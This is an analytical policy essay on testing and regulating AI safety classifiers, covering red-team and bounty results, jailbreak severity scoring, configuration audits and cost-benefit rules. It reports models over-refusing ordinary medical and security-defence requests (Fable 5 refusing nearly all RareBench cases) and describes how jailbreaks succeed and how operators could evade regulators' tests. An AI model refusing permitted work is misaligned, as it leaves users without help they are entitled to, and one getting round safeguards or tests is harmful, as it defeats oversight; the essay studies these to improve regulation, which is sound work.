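Fable 5's launch tests gave very different results. One outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, sent harmful cybersecurity requests with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) broke the same safeguards within hours, at least for single exchanges. The outside red-team study found a similar pattern across 7,826 harmful goals. Disguises that didn't change in response to refusals almost never worked on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, and most successes came from attacks that adapted.

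OpenAI runs a second test in which automated attackers revise their approach over several turns. The attackers get *n* attempts, and Astra passes only if it withstands all of them. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, though the result still depends on how good the automated attackers are. NIST, the US standards agency, argues in its publication AI 800-3 that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing their results. A company that followed this advice would have to state when it had assumed independence.

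### Expert red teams and bug bounties

A red team is a group of specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty offers a wider group rewards for successful attacks. Anthropic used both on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, or on very similar ones attached to Opus 4.8.

| Testers | Reported effort | Result by launch |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single exchanges, then some multi-step tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
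| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier method, about five more on a universal jailbreak | One method that could exploit a Firefox flaw, some simpler successes, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No successful attack |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful attack |

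AISI found a weakness in its first few hours that 1,000 hours of public effort had not revealed, so a regulator shouldn't treat all hours of testing as equal. AISI's early success was on single questions, whereas bounty participants had to complete whole tasks. They also couldn't use the API to automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

If the private bounty's 2,000 submissions had been independent, they would have supported a miss rate below 0.15%. AISI's result shows that this figure would have guaranteed little protection against experts.

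A successful red team shows that a weakness exists and roughly how much skill and time are needed to find it. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because better attackers might have succeeded. Bounties bring in people with more varied ideas and can stay open after release, but few reports may mean that skilled people have lost interest. Anthropic started paying its private testers by the hour because it worried they would give up on such a difficult challenge.

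Developers also increasingly automate the search for jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) looking for universal jailbreaks. GPU-hours are easy to audit, but the number needed to find a jailbreak depends on how efficient the attacking software is as well as how strong the safeguard is.

### What the government institutes have found

AISI has broken the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In spring 2026, the institute needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. It shares such findings with developers so they can fix their systems.

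Safeguards have become harder to break. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break them rose from ten minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in expert effort, which matches those figures. Davies also found that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, a difference that a single rating for a model would hide.

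The times of seven hours in 2025, six hours for ChatGPT and "a few hours" for Fable 5 don't show that safeguards got worse. AISI specifically warned against using its time for Fable 5 to compare models. It had little time before launch and had to adapt its methods to long tasks that an AI agent carries out. The tests also covered different subjects and defined success differently. To compare companies, a regulator would need the same team to attack their safeguards with the same tools, access and targets.

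CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which NIST now calls CAISSI, has agreements that allow this kind of testing. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the agreements give the centre access to models before and after release, and exempt it from terms of service that would prevent it from trying to jailbreak the models. The centre can also share results with developers confidentially.

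Less is public about what the centre has found. NIST's recent announcements mostly concern the capabilities of Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic announced the centre's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards but did not say how many hours the testers spent, how many attempts they made or what the miss rates were. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reported that the centre had verified the new classifier's 99% block rate, but Anthropic's announcement said only that the centre had tested the safeguards and reached the general verdict. A government tester can publish its hours, level of access and results without revealing its attack methods.

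### Grading the jailbreaks that testers find

A test report also needs to distinguish a jailbreak that unlocks routine debugging from one that makes a model useful to a criminal group. After the June dispute, Anthropic and its industry partners began drafting a scale, now called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
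|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same thing | The output greatly speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

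The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4: none, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick repair is possible, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

Capability gain depends on the other tools available when the assessor scores the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would no longer help an attacker do anything new.

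Scoring a jailbreak by how much help it gives attackers beyond what they can get elsewhere is a reasonable way to decide which repairs are urgent. If a free tool gives the same help, fixing one chatbot won't protect many people. But a jailbreak's score can fall even when the safeguard hasn't improved, because one developer's weak safeguards could lower the scores of jailbreaks at every other company. A regulator should therefore also record what each jailbreak produced, so that it can notice when several companies are exposing the same dangerous ability.

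CVSS, on which the scale is modeled, has a mixed record with software flaws. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone worked about as well as choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a system that considers more of a flaw's context. A jailbreak's danger also depends on context, since the same jailbreak can be far less dangerous in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's servers.

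Resilient Cyber also argues that an independent body should own the scale, since the companies drafting it make the models that will be scored on it. Its author helped found a competing scoring project, but the objection is still good. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in the June bypass, so the company's own scale would probably have put the incident at or near the bottom. An outside body should at least set the baseline for measuring capability gain.

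### Checking the setting in use

A developer can unintentionally test one configuration and run another. OpenAI published Astra's scores on a set of health questions in early September 2026 and corrected them on September 22 because it had misconfigured the test. A service can also run several configurations at once. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers risky, and one of its interfaces lacks the new monitor for misbehaving agents.

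The easiest check is for an inspector to compare the version tested with the company's configuration log, which records every change to a setting, when it took effect, who approved it and which customers it covered. But the company writes the log and could later change an entry.

Signed records make it harder to alter a log unnoticed. The company's server adds a digital signature to each entry, along with a short code calculated from the previous entry, and sends a copy to the regulator. If anyone later changes or deletes an entry, the copies no longer match. But a signature can't prove that the entry was true when it was written. Some processors can help by signing a code calculated from the software they have loaded, so that an inspector can compare it with the code for the tested version. The code has to cover the threshold and the list of blocked topics as well as the classifier, since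 a company may store them separately.

Inspectors can also send unannounced test requests through ordinary accounts. This takes far fewer requests than measuring strength, because the inspector only has to tell one known setting from another. Suppose the high setting stops 99% of a set of test requests and the medium setting stops 90%. The inspector sends 50 and investigates if three or more get through. If the company is using the high setting, the inspector will investigate needlessly only about 1% of the time. If it has switched to medium, the inspector will notice about 89% of the time.

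Inspectors could test the safeguard with harmless questions close to the threshold, which the high setting blocks and the medium setting allows. They should spread these questions across accounts, regions and interfaces, since an account that sends 50 suspicious requests may end up on a stricter setting than ordinary users get. If the company can identify the inspectors, it can treat their requests differently, much as a defeat device lowers a car's emissions when it detects a test.

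Sampling real traffic avoids that problem but intrudes much more on privacy. In the opening example, the medium setting missed ten harmful requests out of a million. An inspector who read 10,000 randomly chosen requests that the classifier had allowed would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one of the ten, and would have read thousands of people's questions about their health, work and families. Choosing requests that scored just below the threshold would improve the odds, but would miss jailbreaks that made a harmful request look completely harmless.

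Sampling is much better for measuring false blocks. The same setting stopped about 5,000 harmless requests, so a random sample of 200 blocked requests would give a good estimate of how many were harmless. The developer could remove names and let a few vetted inspectors read the sample on its own computers, so the regulator received only the counts. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without handing it over. Some business customers have negotiated promises that AI companies won't keep their data, so the regulator would need an exception or a test that didn't rely on stored conversations.

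All of these checks need repeating. Anthropic updates its classifier configurations on a different schedule from its models, and describes Fable 5's results as a "point-in-time snapshot". A regulator could send unannounced requests every week and rerun the fixed test whenever the company changed a classifier, threshold or fallback model. Experts could attack the safeguard again after any major change or any jailbreak at CJS level 3 or above. Testers should also retry old jailbreaks, as OpenAI does before a release, because a new classifier can bring back a weakness that an earlier one fixed.

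### Who tests, and who pays them

A tester who depends on the company for future work has a reason not to test thoroughly. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. The state required certain polluting plants to submit annual audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 plants, of which 233 were randomly assigned to a new audit system and 240 stayed under the old one.

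Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it didn't. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest cuts at the worst polluters. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show which change mattered most.

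An AI regulator could copy most of this system. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would choose a qualified tester for each audit and have a second team repeat some of the work. But a red-team test is harder to repeat than a chimney measurement. If the second team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first may have been dishonest, less skilled or unlucky. The regulator should therefore judge auditors' honesty mainly on work that others can reproduce, such as configuration checks and fixed tests, and pay auditors a bonus for each serious jailbreak they find.

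In 2026 policymakers were also considering whether to put government examiners inside AI companies. Martino Lena reports that Hungary proposed stationing EU safety teams in frontier labs. The main alternative is to let developers hire outside auditors, as Illinois law and Anthropic's draft bill do. Anthropic has already invited outside evaluators in, but this arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one, even if the evaluators do excellent work.

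Hired specialists have advantages. OpenAI used four private red-team firms for Astra, and they knew its systems well from long relationships with the company. OpenAI also let them see which layer had blocked an attack, which made weaknesses easier to find. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That result would be more convincing if someone other than OpenAI had chosen the firms and set the criteria.

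Embedded government examiners would not depend on the developer for their next contract. They could look at logs every day, notice an unannounced change and question the engineer who made it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at power plants and moves them to other sites after several years so they don't become too close to the people they inspect. A 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

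Governments may also struggle to hire enough examiners. AISI has £360 million in government funding, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI pays staff below senior level up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. But even a well-funded institute can lose access when testing is voluntary. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic didn't give AISI pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. This came after an AISI test in which an earlier model had targeted a real software project.

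Embedded examiners and outside auditors would work best with different jobs. A small group of examiners could check logs and live settings, which requires constant access but less specialized skill. Specialist firms could test the safeguards by attacking them, if the regulator chose and paid the firms. AISI or CAISI could then repeat a random sample of these tests, with a legal right of access that a developer couldn't withdraw after a bad result.

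## Weighing the costs and benefits of a stricter setting

Even when an inspector confirms that a company runs the setting it claims, that setting can be too strict or too loose. In the opening example, moving from medium to high stopped nine more harmful requests and blocked about 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 5,000 for each harmful one. Whether the high setting is better depends on how much harm comes from missing a harmful request and from blocking a harmless one.

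### The break-even rule

Let *H* be the average harm from a miss and *c* the average cost of a false block, both in dollars. The high setting prevents nine misses, saving 9*H*, and adds 45,000 false blocks, costing 45,000*c*. It is therefore worthwhile when 9*H* > 45,000*c*, or *H* > 5,000*c*. In general, the stricter of two settings is worthwhile when *H* exceeds *c* multiplied by the number of extra false blocks per extra harmful request stopped.

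If a false block wastes one minute of a user's time, and that time is worth $30 an hour, the block costs $0.50. The break-even harm is then $2,500. The break-even harm is $112.50 for the move from low to medium, where the ratio is 225. A regulator that puts the average harm of a miss at $1,000 should therefore choose medium.

The result also depends on how common harmful requests are. Moving from medium to high blocks an extra 4.5% of harmless requests and stops an extra 9% of harmful ones. If *p* is the harmful share of all requests, the number of extra harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped is 0.045(1 − *p*) / (0.09*p*), which is about 1/(2*p*) when *p* is small.

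| Harmful share of requests | Extra false blocks per extra harmful request stopped | Break-even harm if a false block costs $0.50 | Break-even harm if it costs $0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 500 | $250 | $25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 5,000 | $2,500 | $250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 50,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 500,000 | $250,000 | $25,000 |

A setting that makes sense for anonymous users can therefore be wasteful for verified biologists, because attackers should be rarer among them. It can also make sense to tighten a safeguard during a wave of attacks and loosen it afterwards.

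A false block does less harm when the user gets an answer from a fallback model. Medical exams give a rough idea of how much less. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave the same questions to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8, its fallback model at launch. They published in July, before Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards.

| Test | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5 correct when it answered | Opus 4.8 correct | Accuracy lost to a fallback, as a share of that lost to a refusal |
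|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% | About 2% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% | About 8% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exam questions, text only) | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% | About 20% |

If a refusal costs $0.50, a fallback on these questions would cost between about 1 and 10 cents, and the break-even harm would fall from $2,500 to between $40 and $500. The estimate is rough because Fable 5's accuracy was measured only on the questions its safeguards let through, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. The lower cost also depends on the fallback working. Okonkwo and colleagues used the models through the API, and all 1,945 refusals they received were labelled as Fable 5, with no sign of an answer from Opus 4.8.

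Fallback also reduces the benefit of a block, because an attacker still gets a weaker model's help. *H* should then count only the additional harm that the stronger model makes possible.

Developers can estimate how many more legitimate requests a stricter setting would block by reviewing a sample of blocked requests, and how many more attacks it would stop by running it on a test set. Nobody has measured the average harm from a missed attack or a false block, or the true share of harmful requests in live traffic. Most disagreements about strictness are about these three numbers.

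### How often a miss leads to harm

Most misses probably do no harm, because the person asking was only curious or could not have carried out the plan. Researchers test the second possibility by measuring "uplift", how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, which found that AI helped novices little. The 153 participants, who had minimal laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

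The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

Experts had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists predicted 40%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields, predicted 16%. A regulator should therefore be wary of setting *H* by asking virologists how useful a model's answers look.

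A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes the trial less reassuring. It draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and join them. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that clumsy lab work was the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did so.

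The models had often given bad advice on this step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about what a miss would do today, though novices with 2026 models might still fail to finish the whole sequence, which involves a lot of other bench work.

AI gives novices much more help with work they can do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. When a safeguard misses a harmful request, the answer therefore seems more useful to an attacker who is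 choosing or designing a virus than to one trying to grow it.

Hacking has no laboratory stage to slow an attacker down. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to break into identical test networks. They paired participants by experience and gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. Participants with AI averaged 65.95 points, and those without it averaged 26.75. Thirteen of the 20 with AI found weaknesses in the protected internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

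Harm from hacking is also easier to price. If a successful break-in costs its victim $1 million and each false block costs $0.50, the high setting is worth its cost as long as more than one miss in 400 leads to a break-in. That rate is plausible for requests to build a working exploit, but probably not for requests to explain what a port scan is. A regulator could reasonably set a strict level for exploit requests and no level for requests for basic explanations.

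The rule counts nine harms as prevented at the high setting, but a person whose request is stopped can try again. Without monitoring to close the account, some of the nine stopped requests would only have been delayed. If a third of the nine later got through, the break-even harm would rise from $2,500 to $3,750.

### When another model gives the same answer

Blocking a request also prevents nothing if the attacker can get equally good help elsewhere, and safeguards differ widely between companies. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) put 141 protein-design requests to 19 leading models in May. The rate of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models failed to refuse even a separate set of 15 requests that every model should refuse. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found a gap of more than 90 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates of answering dangerous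 biology questions.

The hacking trial shows that alternative models can be good enough to provide uplift. Its participants used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it supports authorised security testing without frequent safety interruptions. A stricter setting at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have changed the uplift they measured.

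The rule can account for this. If 80% of blocked attackers get the same help from another model, blocking prevents only a fifth of the harm, and the break-even harm rises from $2,500 to $12,500. If the share is 99%, the break-even harm is $250,000.

Blocking a request still has some value while the best hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones, because the attacker may not get an equally good answer elsewhere. Even some of the best models of their time gave wrong advice in the 2025 laboratory trial, so an attacker who has to settle for a model that is a year behind may lose weeks to its errors. Some attackers will also give up instead of trying other models. The value of blocking a request shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

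A regulator also weighs different costs and benefits than a single company does. If one company tightens its safeguards alone, attackers may switch to its competitors. A minimum level for every hosted model removes those alternatives, though attackers could still use models that people have already downloaded. The minimum can therefore be worth imposing even when no company would gain by adopting it alone.

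### How to count rare catastrophes

In biology, nearly all of the expected harm comes from an epidemic that may never happen. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic without help from advanced AI. The chance rises to about 1% if AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. His range for total deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so the central estimate alone is a weak basis for a decision.

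We can convert this into an expected harm for each miss by multiplying each outcome by its probability. Suppose AI has reached those abilities and all of the added harm comes from *N* harmful requests a year, each equally likely to cause harm. The average harm per request is then $100 billion divided by *N*, which exceeds $2,500 as long as *N* is below 40 million. Forty million requests a year for help with biological weapons would be a lot, so on these assumptions the benefits of the high setting easily exceed its costs.

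Almost none of those requests would come from someone able to carry out an attack. Righetti's estimates imply that about once every 20 years, someone who could make such a virus, and whom nobody would stop, tries to do so. The benefit of the high setting depends on whether it stops that person, but it wrongly blocks requests every day.

This kind of arithmetic becomes unreliable when taken further. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central estimate, would cost about $21 trillion at the same value per death. The high setting would then be justified if a miss had more than about a 1 in 8 billion chance of causing such an epidemic. Nobody can tell that chance from 1 in 800 billion. The same argument can also count against the high setting, which blocks some people working on vaccines and treatments. If each false block had a 1 in 42 trillion chance of letting an equally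 bad epidemic happen, the benefit would disappear.

Break-even analysis is a more modest use of the same numbers. A regulator calculates how likely a miss must be to cause a catastrophe before the stricter setting is worthwhile, then asks whether the evidence makes a probability that high plausible. When the evidence is as limited as it is in biology, this doesn't settle whether the stricter setting is worthwhile, but officials can see which number they disagree about.

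Regulators taking a precautionary approach would tighten the safeguard without waiting for an estimate of how likely an epidemic is, because an epidemic, unlike a false block, can't be undone. If they applied this approach without limit, they would always choose the strictest setting, even one that refuses every biology request. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

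Adjustable safeguards make this dilemma less severe because a regulator can reverse a mistaken setting far more easily than a mistaken design requirement. It is therefore reasonable for the regulator to require a strict setting for a new model in subjects where someone can describe a plausible way for a missed harmful request to lead to mass deaths, provided that the setting expires unless the regulator renews it. For most cyberattacks, the harm is frequent and limited enough that the regulator can rely on an ordinary expected-value calculation.

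Other defences also affect how much a stricter setting would help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, whether on purpose or by accident. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The last figure combines the two protections, so it doesn't show how much a better classifier would reduce the risk alone, let alone how much moving it from medium to high would.

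After seeing the laboratory trial, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would roughly double the risk of a major outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently expect much of the difficulty to be in steps that AI would not make easier.

### Who bears the false blocks

An average cost of $0.50 does not show the large differences between users. If 1% of false blocks cost $500 each because they stall an experiment or delay a security fix, and the rest cost $0.50, the average is about $5.50. The break-even harm then rises from $2,500 to about $27,500, and the result depends mostly on the 450 costly blocks out of 45,000. Tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) give some idea of who receives those blocks.

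In July, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases (99.4%) on RareBench, a test in which models must name the most likely rare diseases from a list of symptoms. Opus 4.8 refused none and ranked the right disease first 27.4% of the time. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the 1,115 refused cases to remove any mention of a clinical system, Fable 5 still refused 1,011.

Refusal rates varied widely by disease. In one group, mostly severe metabolic disorders in children, the model refused 99.7% of cases. In another, where the cases that got answers were nearly all adult autoimmune diseases, it refused 48.8%. The paper attributes these rates to the original wording, but the underlying counts add up to exactly 1,115 cases and 1,011 refusals, so the rates almost certainly come from the reworded test.

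On the licensing questions, medical students would have noticed the blocks more than practising doctors. About 92% of the refused questions came from the basic-science part of the exam, which supplied only 45% of the questions Fable 5 answered. Most of the blocks were also unrelated to the questions' difficulty. Of the 258 questions Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models in the study.

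For researchers who use AI agents, one refusal can also stop a whole chain of work. If a protein-design project needs 20 separate requests and each has a 5% chance of a false block on the high setting, the project has a 64% chance of at least one interruption. On medium, the chance is about 10%. Researchers then have to restart the project after a false block or have a person watch over it.

Stricter refusal doesn't reliably give more protection. Weidener and colleagues compared how often models refused requests about dangerous proteins with how often they refused the same requests about harmless human ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at telling the two apart than earlier versions, and no better at catching the dangerous requests. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating them but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals followed the wording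 of a request more than the biology in it, which may help explain these results. An agent could therefore refuse routine work that contained an alarming word and miss a hazard hidden in a protein file. *BioTIER* concluded, more hopefully, that developers can increase refusals on high-risk topics without increasing them across the rest of biology.

Security defenders have to use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests containing attack language as those without it. Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The most critical defensive tasks had the highest refusal rates. This matters for the break-even rule because a false block that leaves a server unprotected can do the same kind of harm as a miss.

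For users of other languages, the evidence is more mixed. *TukaBench* (2026) tested models in English and six African languages and found that they often refused nearly half of a set of harmless requests. The clearest difference between languages was that models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers to requests in African languages. A regulator that counted only refusals would miss this problem, and loosening a classifier would not reduce it. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked older models to rewrite hateful text in milder language. False refusals were much more common in Spanish than in Chinese, so a company that meets a limit on false blocks in one language may exceed it in another.

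These rates all depend on how the researchers chose the requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on an older set of harmless requests, and 15.2% to 45.2% on a newer set designed to provoke mistakes. The newer sets are useful for comparing models, but multiplying their rates by a company's traffic would greatly exaggerate how many people it turns away.

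Changing a setting would also fix only some of these refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set, the classifier around Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of requests, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Turning the classifier off would therefore leave about a quarter of the refusals in place. When a regulator weighs the drawbacks of a stricter setting, it should count only the blocks that setting causes.

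### Small operators and users who leave

A stricter setting costs a large developer very little to run, since the computing cost of the best classifiers has fallen to less than 1% of the model's own. Proving that the setting works costs more, and that cost is the same for a small business as for a large one. If experts charge $150 an hour, the 500 hours of expert attack in the draft performance standard would cost $75,000, whether the service handles a million requests a year or a hundred million.

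| Requests a year | Extra harmful requests stopped by moving to high | Testing cost for each one | Break-even harm, including false blocks at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 | About $8,300 | About $10,800 |
| 10 million | 90 | About $830 | About $3,300 |
| 100 million | 900 | About $83 | About $2,600 |

For the smallest service, testing costs more than three times as much as all the extra false blocks. A rule that required every operator to test its own safeguards would therefore favour large companies without making anyone much safer. Most small operators rent a model that comes with the developer's safeguards, so the developer could pay for one test and each operator would only have to show that it had kept the tested setting. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can't rely on a developer in this way, but it could use a classifier that a regulator had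 already tested, with a short check that it was installed properly.

Regulators should not expect operators to produce evidence of uplift, because few could repeat an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people for each new model. A government or an industry fund would have to pay for such trials and share the results.

Users who find a safeguard too strict can also leave, and this has become easy for security work. In the survey that Yu and colleagues ran alongside their trial, 159 of 167 people with security testing experience had used AI tools for it in the previous year. More than half of those users relied mainly on general coding agents, some of which can run on another company's model. The trial used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, with DeepSeek's model instead of Claude. A tester who tires of refusals may therefore be able to keep the same tool and change only the model.

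The survey shows how widely testers use AI, and the choice of DeepSeek shows that safety interruptions can influence which model people pick. Neither shows how many users change models because of a block. Switching reduces the harm of a false block to the user, who soon has a working alternative, but increases the harm to everyone else. The developer can no longer monitor the account, and if the new model has no safeguards, a setting for one subject has led the user to lose protection in every subject.

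A company could measure this by raising the setting for a random half of its accounts for a month. Comparing the two halves would show how many people stopped asking about the affected subject or closed their accounts, and a survey of those who stayed would give a first estimate of how much a false block harms them. The company would have to run the experiment on a subject where the medium setting is already safe enough for everyone. It would probably have to start with routine security questions and leave out virology.

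## How operators could game the levels, and what limits it

A company that loses customers over a strict setting has a reason to make its safeguards look stricter than they are. It could game the test, exploit the boundary between risk tiers, choose a lenient tester, vet users loosely, or weaken the settings after approval. The best-documented cases of such gaming come from cars and finance. For AI, there is good evidence of it in chatbot rankings and one disputed case involving safeguards, so most of the argument has to rest on other industries.

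### Cars that detected the test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's case covered about 590,000 vehicles in the United States. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

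Outsiders exposed it by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars in ordinary traffic around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The contract was for about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the project. The team submitted its report in May 2014. A timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), dates the Volkswagen engineers' admission to September 2015.

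An AI company could cheat as Volkswagen did in emissions tests, by running its classifier at high for the regulator's test account and at medium for everyone else. Volkswagen had to write special software, but a company that already sells different settings to different customers would only have to change the setting for one account. The company could also mislead a tester unintentionally, because a tester's account may look risky enough to trigger the stricter refusals that OpenAI, for example, applies to such accounts.

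The law has struggled with products that perform better in tests than in use for ordinary engineering reasons. About 1.6 million diesel owners sued a wide range of carmakers in England over roughly 40 alleged defeat devices. Most of these did not detect the test, but the emissions controls worked less well outside test conditions, for instance in cold weather. The judge, Cockerill (2026), observed that the owners' reading of the law would have outlawed nearly every diesel car of the period, while some manufacturers' reading came close to allowing anything as long as the car passed the test.

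In July 2026 the judge in the English diesel emissions suits defined prohibited devices narrowly. The definition covers only devices with an "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the emissions controls work differently when they sense the test, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), said that three of the 20 sample vehicles contained a prohibited device. The EU's top court has read the ban much more broadly. Applying its rulings, the ICCT's *Reassessing NOX emissions from diesel cars* (2023) counted 66 models whose makers had described strategies that should now count as prohibited. The English ruling may not last, since the law firm Duane Morris expects appeals (*Dieselgate England*, 2026).

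An AI rule that only banned deliberately detecting the test would therefore leave a large gap. The EU has a better approach for new cars. Carmakers must declare every strategy that changes how the emissions controls work, and an undeclared strategy is a breach in itself. A regulator could require AI companies to declare every condition that changes a safeguard's setting, such as the customer, the region or the account's history. Inspectors could then test under each condition, and the regulator would not have to prove intent.

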